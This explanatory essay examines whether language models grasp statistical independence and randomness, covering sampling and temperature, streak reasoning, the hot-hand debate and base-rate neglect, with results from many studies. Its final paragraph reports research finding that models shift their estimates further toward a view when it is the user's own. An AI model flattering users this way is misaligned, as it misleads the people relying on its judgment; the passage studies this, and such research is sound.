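# Whether language models understand statistical independence and randomness

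## Independence, randomness and how a language model makes a choice

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can explain the rules of probability in detail. Users also have them break ties, make arbitrary choices and stand in for a coin flip, as Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. But a model can state that a fair draw from 1 to 100 gives each number one chance in a hundred, and then return 42 most of the time when asked for such a draw. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) got 42 in 78% of their calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that could describe simple sets of odds accurately.

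Whether a language model understands randomness depends on what "randomness" means, and working that out requires some probability theory and some knowledge of how a model produces its answers.

### Independent events and independent draws

Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In symbols, A and B are independent when

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

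If you toss a fair penny and a fair dime, the four possible results are equally likely, so both coins land heads with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. If you learn that the penny landed heads, two results remain, and the dime shows heads in one of them, so its chance of heads is still 1/2. If you glue the coins together so that they always land the same way up, each coin still lands heads half the time, so nobody could discover the connection by studying either coin alone. But both now land heads with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, and seeing the penny is enough to know how the dime landed.

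Independent draws are repeated choices from one fixed distribution (a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each), none of which depends on the others. Tosses of a fair coin are independent draws, and so are rolls of a loaded die, because the outcomes don't have to be equally likely. For a fixed prompt and no conversation history, as Ansari explains, a language model defines exactly one probability distribution over what comes next. If the same prompt is sent in a hundred separate calls, which are requests with no memory of one another, the answers are independent draws from that distribution, as long as the provider changes nothing in between. A long run of 42s from separate calls therefore comes from the wrong distribution, but the draws are still independent.

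Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, but not to someone who does not know it. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and someone takes one without looking. The chance of heads on the first toss is ½, but the chance of two heads in a row is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, far above the 0.25 that independence would give. Each toss is evidence about which coin the person took, and so about the next toss.

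The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* gives the general rule that confidence in an outcome should equal the average of the possible chances, each weighted by one's confidence that it is the true one. One head raises the weight on the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chance of a second head becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, that a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else that bears on it, should be exactly that confident of it. After five heads, the sensible forecast is still 1/2 for a coin known to be fair but nearly 0.9 for a coin from the drawer, so a test question that leaves out which coin is being tossed has no single right answer.

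### Random processes and random-looking results

A fair coin is as likely to give HHHHHH as HTTHTH. Each is one of 64 possible sequences of six tosses, and each has probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. Most people still find the mixed sequence more random, and that impression has some basis, because 20 of the 64 sequences have three heads and three tails, while only one has six heads. Getting some mixed sequence is therefore much more likely than getting six heads, even though each individual sequence is equally likely.

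Eagle's *Probability and Randomness* distinguishes random processes from random products. A random process involves genuine chance, while a random product is a disorderly series of outcomes, whatever produced it. The two usually go together, but a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Eagle also imagines someone who repeatedly rolls two dice and writes down 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Every entry is due to chance, but the record is nearly all zeros, so anyone who always bets on 0 will almost always win.

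How disorderly a sequence looks can itself be measured. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, take over a score from cognitive science:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random source) − log P(x | non-random source).

A random source gives every sequence of n tosses the probability 2⁻ⁿ. A non-random source gives it 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The score compares these two explanations of where a sequence came from. One H followed by seven Ts has a short description, so the non-random source gives it a relatively high probability and the score is low. TTHTHHTH takes longer to describe and scores higher. This comparison is useful for an unfamiliar coin, but when everyone knows the coin is fair, the source is not in question and the score has no bearing on the next toss.

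### Physical noise, seeds and the limits of testing

Computers get random numbers from physical processes or from arithmetic. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists physical sources such as thermal noise in circuits and radioactive decay. Hardware can measure these and turn the readings into bits.

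The arithmetical method is a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random to anyone who does not know its starting value, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same output. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. Anyone who knows this rule and sees one number can work out the rest.

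Serious generators have far larger internal states and do not reveal them. Barker and colleagues set the standard by comparison with an ideal source, whose bits are unbiased and independent of one another. An adversary with limited computing power should be unable to tell the two apart reliably. If the generator has a security strength of s bits and the adversary can perform 2ʷ computations, with w no greater than s, the chance of guessing correctly which source produced the output should be no better than

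1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε,

where ε is negligible. For a 128-bit generator and an adversary who can afford 2⁶⁴ computations, the middle term is 2⁻⁶⁵. The adversary might as well toss a coin.

No finite test can prove that a sequence is random. A statistical test measures some feature of the sequence, such as the share of 1s, and calculates how often a perfect generator would do as badly. A perfect generator sometimes does that badly, so failing is evidence of a flaw but not proof. Passing is even less conclusive. The toy generator is completely predictable, yet it would get a perfect score on a simple count because it visits every number from 0 to 15 exactly once before it repeats. A deterministic program could produce any finite sequence, if only by storing and printing it. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, uses this point against theories that define randomness by the pattern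 of outcomes alone. For engineers, it means that someone has to examine how the generator works, as Barker (2000) advised in a NIST bulletin. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), who wrote up NIST's collection of tests, recommend them only as a first step.

"True randomness" can mean genuine chance in nature, and by that standard no pseudo-random generator qualifies, however good it is. Eagle argued in 2005 for a broader definition, in which randomness is unpredictability to a given observer. An event is random for an observer if taking into account everything they can currently observe doesn't change the probability the best available theory already gave the event. Eagle illustrates this with an experiment devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenter gives her eight cups in a scrambled order,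 four of them milk-first. The order has to be random to her, even though the experimenter has to know it to interpret the results.

Eagle judges predictability by the best theory available to a whole community of predictors, so one person's ignorance does not make an event random. A weak chess player cannot predict a master's moves, but they are not random, because other people, including the master, can foresee them. Similarly, someone who asks a language model for one random number may not know that it will answer 42, but anyone who has asked it fifty times does, so by this standard the choice was never random.

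### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token it could write next, the network computes a raw score called a logit. Software then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. In a simplified coin-flip request with only two possible tokens, "heads" has a logit of 2 and "tails" has a logit of 0.

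| Temperature | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

A higher temperature brings the probabilities of two options closer together, but no finite temperature makes them equal unless their logits are equal. A 70/30 choice at temperature 1 requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between their logits.

In the last step, ordinary software draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator and looks up which outcome it corresponds to. At temperature 1 in the example, anything below 0.881 gives "heads" and anything above it gives "tails". *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as external to the model. The network only supplies the probabilities. Even a perfect random generator gives biased output if those probabilities are wrong, so *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*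 (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) sets two conditions for unbiased output: the model must give each outcome the right probability, and the software that makes the draw must preserve it.

Some answers take more than one token. If a model writes 42 as "4" and then "2", the probability of the answer is the probability of "4", times the probability of "2" after "4", times the probability of stopping there. Ansari includes the stopping term because the probability of 1 would otherwise include the probability of 17, which begins with the same digit. Temperature acts on each step separately. Actions can also take several tokens, and Gu and colleagues observe that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same one, so the probability of the first token does not distinguish between the two directions.

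Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is sampled, but the number may be determined well before the answer, in which case the final draw has little effect. When a model lists several random numbers in one response, the network computes the logits for each number from text that includes the previous ones, so later numbers can depend on earlier ones. Generating each number in a separate call prevents this dependence.

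The odds come from training, which has two broad phases. Developers first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example answers, human or automated preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. Post-training can change the odds a great deal, but the model still computes logits and a token is still drawn in the same way. Gu and colleagues asked models for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9, with written reasoning switched off, and read the probabilities directly. OLMo3-7B-Think, a post-trained model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

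### Three things "understanding" might mean

Understanding chance might mean being able to judge chance events. For example, a model might recognise that past flips of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, but that past flips of a bent coin with an unknown bias do. Such questions have correct answers, so a single reply is enough to check a single case.

Estimating probabilities is a different ability. A model has to combine a base rate, which is how common something is in general, with evidence about the particular case. Independence matters here too, because two reports should not count as separate evidence if one copies the other. A tester can compare the model's estimate with the calculated probability.

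Another ability is choosing according to stated odds. The model has a target distribution, the probabilities that it has been told or ought to follow, and must make choices that match it. No single reply can be right or wrong, so we can detect a failure only by examining the model's probabilities or tallying many replies. Bigelow and colleagues note that the ideal response to a request to flip a fair coin is an even spread of probability over heads and tails, not any particular sequence. In people, this ability can lag behind the others, as many who know how coins behave cannot make up a convincing series of tosses.

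To choose with a stated probability, a model has to get a random number and apply the odds to it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports on six models told to take an option with probability 1/10. Five of them never took it, in 120 or 480 choices each, and the sixth, Nemotron, took it 2.1% of the time. When a random draw was available, the same six took the option between 7.5% and 11.7% of the time. They had mainly lacked the random number, since they applied the stated odds reasonably well once they had one.

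## Asking a model about streaks

Questions about streaks are a simple way to test whether someone can reason about independent events. After five heads from a coin known to be fair, many people expect tails, although the chance of heads is still 1/2. Expecting an independent process to reverse after a streak is called the gambler's fallacy.

### Why people misread streaks

Over a very large number of tosses, the share of heads from a fair coin gets close to one half. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1971 that people expect the same of small samples, and called this belief in the "law of small numbers". Five heads in a row then seem unlikely to come from a fair coin, and a tail seems necessary to restore the balance. But the share approaches one half without any such correction. If a thousand more tosses follow the five heads, the expected total is 505 heads out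 of 1,005, or 50.2%. The later tosses aren't expected to cancel the five extra heads, which simply become a small part of the total.

The hot-hand belief is the opposite expectation, that a streak will continue. The name comes from basketball, where fans and players say that a shooter who has scored several times in a row has a "hot hand" and is likely to score again. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the psychology as background to tests of language models, reports that the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2002 how the same belief in small numbers can lead to both expectations, depending on the context.

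This can happen to someone who thinks of every ten coin tosses as ten cards, five marked heads and five marked tails, dealt without replacement. After three heads, only two of the seven remaining cards are heads, so this person puts the chance of another head at 29%. Now suppose the same person watches a basketball player who may be better than average, where an average player scores on half of all shots. Reasoning as with the cards, the person would expect an average player to score three times in a row with probability 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 12. If shots are independent, the probability is 1 in 8. The streak therefore seems more surprising for an average player than it should, and the person is too quick to decide that the player is exceptional.

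### When a streak is evidence

It is not always a mistake to expect more heads after five heads. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the coin has heads on both sides, and that otherwise it is fair. A two-headed coin is certain to give five heads, while a fair coin does so once in 32 attempts. After five heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/32) ≈ 0.24.

The chance of another head is then 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 1/2, or about 62%. After ten heads, the same calculation gives a 91% chance that the coin is two-headed and a 96% chance that the next toss will be heads.

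If nothing at all is known about the coin, a common assumption is that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of heads on the next toss is then

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of tosses),

which is 6/7 after five heads. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, use this formula as the standard against which they measure models. It works as if the observer had already seen one head and one tail before the first toss.

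The gambler's expectation is sometimes correct. If someone deals five red cards from a shuffled pack of 52, only 21 of the remaining 47 cards are red, so the next one is more likely to be black.

| What is known | Chance that a streak of five continues |
| --- | --- |
| The coin is fair | 50% |
| The coin is fair, with a 1% chance that it is two-headed | 62% |
| Every bias is equally likely | 86% |
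| Red cards from a shuffled pack, without replacement | 45% |

The streak is the same length in every row, so the correct answer depends on how the outcomes were produced. A model that always replies "one half, because the events are independent" gets only the first row right. If it always predicts that the streak will continue, it gets the second and third rows roughly right but the first wrong. A good test therefore includes both cases where a streak should change the forecast and cases where it should not. It must also state what is known about the coin, because otherwise a sensible reply could be marked down.

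### The hot hand and a mistake in measuring streaks

For about thirty years, belief in the hot hand was psychology's standard example of people seeing patterns in chance. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky analysed basketball shooting in 1985 and concluded that players were no more likely than usual to score after a run of successes. They described shooting as "analogous to coin tossing". Players and coaches never accepted this, and many researchers took their refusal as a sign of how strong the illusion was.

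Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in how the 1985 study measured streaks. If you toss a fair coin three times and calculate the share of heads among the tosses that come straight after a head, that share averages less than one half. Two of the eight equally likely sequences, TTT and TTH, are left out of the average because no toss follows a head. The other six are as follows.

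| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the last column is 2½ divided by 6, which is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. The six sequences contain eight tosses that follow a head, and four of those are heads. The difference comes from averaging by sequence. HHH contributes two heads and HTT contributes one tail, but each sequence counts once. A head after a head extends the streak and so creates another toss to record, while a tail ends the streak. Tails therefore tend to occur in sequences with fewer recorded tosses, where each toss has more weight.

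The bias shrinks as sequences get longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the average share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. A basketball player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would therefore seem, on average, to score less often after a run of successes. A player who still scores half the time after such runs is doing better than chance predicts. The same bias could mislead anyone who checks whether a language model's simulated coin tosses alternate too often.

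When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the 1985 data showed significant streak shooting, with large effects. The correction also reversed the result of a later study that closely followed the original design, and an unbiased test reversed the result of another well-known replication. Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that the hot hand is real and that believing in it is not an illusion.

Miller and Sanjurjo accept that people who believe in the hot hand may overestimate or underestimate its effect, or fail to recognise a hot hand when one occurs. Their evidence also comes from controlled shooting sessions. In a real game, defenders can respond to a player who keeps scoring, and the player may try harder shots, so a fan who sees a streak still can't be sure what it predicts. Basketball is therefore a poor subject for testing language models. For decades, the textbook answer was that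 shots are independent and the hot hand is a fallacy, and a model could easily have learned that answer from older texts.

### What models answer

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve language models sixteen classic questions from psychology, repeating each question 100 times per model. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results don't cover newer ones. One question, about the gambler's fallacy, described an unbiased coin tossed 150 times, with a head on the last toss, and asked for the probability of a tail on the next one. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, the four most capable models in the study, each gave the right answer all 100 times.

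This was an easy test. The question calls the coin unbiased and mentions only one head, not a streak, so a model with no grasp of when streaks matter could still pass by associating "unbiased coin" with "one half". The test also had no question about a coin that might be biased, so a model that never updates on past flips would have got full marks.

The coin question was one of ten about beliefs, which also covered base rates, anchoring and overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to each of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same generation, did so on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Larger and newer models in the other families also tended to do better.

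Three of the ten questions tested the law of small numbers, and they are more informative than the coin question. In the best-known one, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and the model has to say which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, this happens on about 15% of days at the small hospital and about 7% at the large one. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time, and Llama 3 70B was right 88 times out of 100.

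Another question applied the same principle to post offices. Every day, 25 men register at one and 100 at the other, and the model has to choose which office more often records an average height of six feet or more. Llama 3 70B got this wrong all 100 times. GPT-4 got it right, but failed all 100 times on a question about guessing the majority colour of beads in an urn. The choice was between 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads and 15 draws from an urn of 100. Each bead is put back before the next draw, so the size of the urn doesn't matter and 15 draws are better than 9. A model that had learned the principle well should not get the hospital question right and then get the post office question wrong every time. Both models seem to have learned some of the answers without learning to apply the principle reliably.

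Bini and colleagues also gave some of the models a forecasting task in which people typically expect too much continuation. Each number in a series equalled a constant, plus a fraction of the previous number, plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0, the numbers are independent draws, and if it is close to 1, a high number usually follows another high number. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied too large a fraction. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value. Telling the models more about how the series worked should have helped, but it made their forecasts more like those of people.

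In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues list "randomness misperception", including the gambler's fallacy, among eleven categories of bias. But they group the categories into four families and test each family with one existing set of questions. The set used for randomness misperception measures such things as whether a model's preference between two answers depends on which comes first. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had high bias scores on that set, from 30% to 66%, but these scores don't show whether the models misjudge streaks.

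### Learning from a series of tosses

Another way to test a model is to show it a series of tosses and measure the probability it assigns to heads on the next toss. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, did this with small open models from several developers, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 and Mistral 7B. They began without showing any tosses, using 50 differently worded prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads, some strongly.

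Next, the researchers stated the bias outright, in sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Base models mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

Example tosses had much more effect. Just three brought Llama-3.1-8B noticeably closer to the right probabilities, although even 100 did not bring it all the way. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models updated in a roughly Bayesian way, combining a starting belief with the evidence in about the right proportions, and that most of their error came from a poor starting belief.

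The models that Gupta and colleagues tested gave recent tosses extra weight. The researchers measured this with a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses. They modelled each forecast as a running count of heads and tails, in which the old counts are multiplied by a discount factor γ at each new toss. With γ = 1, all tosses count equally. The best fit for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, which gives it an effective memory of about eight tosses. For the post-trained version it was 0.47, or about two tosses.

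We can use the paper's formula to work out how such a short memory would affect forecasts after a streak. Starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, a forecaster with γ = 0.47 who saw five heads would give a 99% chance of another head, while one who weighs all tosses equally would give 86%. If the next toss were a tail, the two forecasts would fall to 46% and 75% respectively. This pattern resembles the hot-hand belief more than the gambler's fallacy. But discounting old tosses was not unreasonable in the experiment, since the coin changed halfway through.

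These results also show why a test should include both coins of known bias and coins of unknown bias. A model that learns from tosses but ignores a stated bias would do fairly well on a coin of unknown bias. But if it were told that a coin was fair and then shown five heads, it would wrongly predict that heads was more likely than tails on the next toss.

In a 2026 study, Samanta and colleagues ran a similar test on seven open models from 2024, drawn from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They showed each model 100 tosses of a coin with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads, and asked it to predict the next toss after each one. All the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or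 1.

The models may have overshot partly because the prompt asked for a prediction rather than a probability. It told them to "Predict the next flip", with heads and tails as the options, and Samanta and colleagues took the probability of the word "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for every toss is heads, so a model that put nearly all its probability on "heads" could have the bias exactly right and be giving its best guess. Asking for the chance of heads as a percentage would distinguish this from a mistaken belief about the bias.

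The order of the options can also distort such tests. Huang and colleagues found that their three models picked the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. If a test always listed "tails" first after a run of heads, this bias could look like the gambler's fallacy. Samanta and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question with the options in every position and combining the results.

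### Betting after wins and losses

A model might answer a question about streaks correctly and still act as if streaks mattered. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Haiku, each played a simulated slot machine with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times its value if it won, so each round lost 10% of the bet on average, and the best strategy was to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could choose anything from $5 to $100.

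Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its own bets. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with fixed bets, compared with between 5% and 72% with free choice. The models that could choose raised the share of their money they bet by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win.

The betting figures don't establish that the models thought a win was due. Someone who believes that luck must even out would be expected to bet more after a loss and less after a win, but these models' figures rose after both. Part of the rise is also arithmetic, because a player who loses $10 out of $100 and bets $10 again has gone from betting 10% of their money to 11% without changing the size of the bet. And because Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, even a model that varied its bets at random would show an average rise after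 both wins and losses.

The models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues searched it for key phrases and found that misjudged probabilities and talk of patterns in the results appeared in the same conditions as the riskiest betting. But the prompts varied, and some raised the possibility of hidden patterns or left out the odds of winning. A player who doesn't know the odds has good reason to learn from wins and losses, as does someone tossing an unfamiliar coin. The study does show that the models took larger risks when they could change their bets. An experiment to show that they treated wins as due would have to state that spins are independent, give the odds, and ask for the chance of winning before each bet.

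### Understanding or a familiar puzzle

The gambler's fallacy appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can answer the standard question correctly from memory. Researchers can check for this by changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this with well-known probability paradoxes in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, so their results are indirect evidence about streaks. They tested eight models from the first half of 2026 and shortly before, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without written reasoning.

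The models' average score was 96% on 50 ordinary textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems chosen because intuition leads people astray. Most of the 20 problems need only elementary probability. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the 20 problems, at 84%. The models were almost perfect on nearly all of the famous paradoxes in their usual wording, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the same paradoxes were disguised.

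A lower score on a disguised puzzle could just mean that the new story is harder to follow. A better check is to alter a familiar puzzle so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two sheep. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining door. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell apart from the ordinary one. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

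Now the contestant should stay. If the chosen door hides the golden sheep, which has probability 1/3, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, also with probability 1/3, the host picks one of the two sheep at random and reveals the ordinary one half the time, for a combined probability of 1/6. If it hid the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the golden one. Staying therefore wins the golden sheep with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. Several models still answered "switch", which suggests they recognised the puzzle and repeated its usual solution.

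Memory may explain part of the 84% score but not all of it, because most of the problems were reworded and that score would be hard to reach by reciting answers. Avena and colleagues noticed that stronger models sometimes recognised the original puzzle despite the rewording, so the true gap between remembering and reasoning could be larger than the measured one. An equivalent test for streaks would show a model the same five heads several times, each time with different facts about the coin, and check whether its answer changes by the right amount.

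Users may also push a model towards the wrong answer, for example by insisting that tails is due. Avena and colleagues added mistaken opinions to their counterintuitive problems. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to the original score when the opinion gave only the number that a typical human bias would produce, and by 34% when it included a plausible but wrong argument written by another model. Every model did worse, and written reasoning, which had helped with the original problems, did not clearly protect against the mistaken opinions.

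## Base rates and evidence that is not independent

After five heads in a row, the chance that a coin is two-headed depends partly on how rare two-headed coins are. Every estimate from evidence works this way, because it has to combine how common something is in general with what has turned up in the particular case. Bayes's rule is the method for combining them, and it is simplest in the form that uses odds:

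posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

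### A detector for harmful requests

Suppose one request in 1,000 to an AI service is harmful. A detector flags 95% of the harmful requests but also 1% of the harmless ones. The prior odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds that a flagged request is harmful are therefore 95 to 999, a probability of 95/1,094, or about 8.7%.

Counting requests gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Most flagged requests are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common.

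Someone who says that a flagged request has about a 95% chance of being harmful is neglecting the base rate. They have confused the chance that a harmful request gets flagged with the chance that a flagged request is harmful. A service that banned every flagged user on this reasoning would ban more than ten harmless users for each harmful one. Ignoring the flag and staying at the base rate of 0.1% would also be a mistake, since a flagged request is 87 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

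### Problems that give all the numbers

In 2023, chatbots were unreliable on this kind of problem. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, used a classic question about mammograms, in which a positive result still leaves breast cancer unlikely. ChatGPT 3.5 got it right in March and wrong in August, while Google's Bard did the reverse. GPT-4, tested only in August, got it right. They then removed the numbers from the question but still asked for a percentage. The expected answer was 7.7%, but both GPT models gave 10% and Bard gave 80%. Marking 10% as wrong is harsh when the question contains no numbers. Bard's 80% is a real confusion, because it matches the share of cancers that the test detects.

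A year later, the best models could usually solve such problems when they had all the numbers. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested fifteen models on 16 probability questions. The strongest group, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged at least 93% on 13 of the questions. A group of small or older models, including GPT-3.5, scored below 30% on nine of them.

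Models that write out their reasoning can still make mistakes when the numbers are hard to pick out. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) gave three of them a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. The cat says that the card is somewhere else. The prior odds are 9 to 1 that the card is next to the cat, and the cat's statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the card is next to the cat and the cat is lying.

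The prompt surrounded these figures with the coordinates of a barn, a cow and other objects. DeepSeek R1 eventually applied Bayes's rule and found the card. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly concluded that the cat was probably telling the truth. Gemini Flash 2.0 answered twice, relying only on the base rate the first time and only on the cat's word the second, so one of its answers was right by luck. Araya then asked the models to count cases instead of using probabilities, which helps people with such problems. This time o3-mini found the correct 180 cases out of 270, but R1 wrote more than 7,000 words and put the chance at 50%. One or two runs per prompt are too few to estimate how often the models fail, but the results show that long reasoning doesn't guarantee the right calculation.

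Results from November 2026 are much better. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75% and six reports of known reliability, and asked for the resulting probability. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all but two of 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, gave the evidence less than a third of its proper weight and often just repeated the base rate, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. None of these base rates was as extreme as 1 in 1,000, but the calculation for rare events is the same.

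### When a base rate is easy to overlook

Outside a textbook, people rarely set out every number and ask for a calculation. Li and Rui tested a model on a less explicit problem, a story about psychologists who had written descriptions of 100 professors. In one version, 75 taught computer science and 25 taught humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The model read one description, of a man called Jason, and had to give the probability that he taught computer science.

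The test works even though nobody can say exactly how strongly a description points to computer science. The prior odds are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of nine, whatever the likelihood ratio is. GPT-4o answered as follows.

| Description and instruction | 75 computer scientists | 25 computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral description | 75% | 25% |
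| Description typical of a computer scientist | 78% | 74% |
| The same typical description, with "compute" in place of "indicate" | 95% | 67% |

GPT-4o used the base rate correctly with the neutral description but almost ignored it with the typical one. If 78% was right for the first group, the answer for the second should have been about 28%. All six models tested did much the same, and people make the same mistake to a lesser degree. Changing one word in the request, from "indicate" to "compute", brought the odds ratio between the two groups back close to nine. GPT-4o could therefore do the calculation, but the original wording didn't prompt it to.

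Using a base rate is harder still when the model has to supply it. Li and Rui described a graduate student called Adam in a way that suited agricultural and veterinary science, a small field. In one version of the questions, GPT-4o estimated that 2% of graduate students were in that field. It also estimated that the description would fit 81% of students in the field and 75% of other students, which made the description almost worthless as evidence. Those figures imply about a 2% chance that Adam was in the field, but GPT-4o put the chance at 44%.

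Rewording the request did not solve this problem. After several increasingly explicit instructions to use Bayes's rule, GPT-4o calculated step by step, but it used 10% to 30% as the field's share of students, although it had given 2% to 4% when asked separately. Li and Rui suspect that training on pairs of better and worse answers teaches models to look for distinctive features and disregard how common things are, but they did not test this. They ran their experiments in the summer of 2024, so the results don't show how well the reasoning models of 2026 supply a missing base rate.

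Comparing a model's answer with its own figures, as in Adam's case, is useful when nobody knows the true probability. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) made this a general method in *BASIL*. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 30% chance and rates the evidence as twice as likely with the outcome as without it. Its final answer should be about 46%, so if it gives 70%, it has updated too far. The method measures only consistency, so a model with a badly wrong base rate can still get a perfect score.

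Atwell and colleagues used the method to study flattery. A user's opinion can be evidence, so moving towards it is not necessarily flattery, but it shouldn't count for more just because it is the user's. The models shifted their estimates further towards an opinion when it was the user's than when it was someone else's. For most models that already tended to change their estimates too much, this made their answers less consistent with their own figures.

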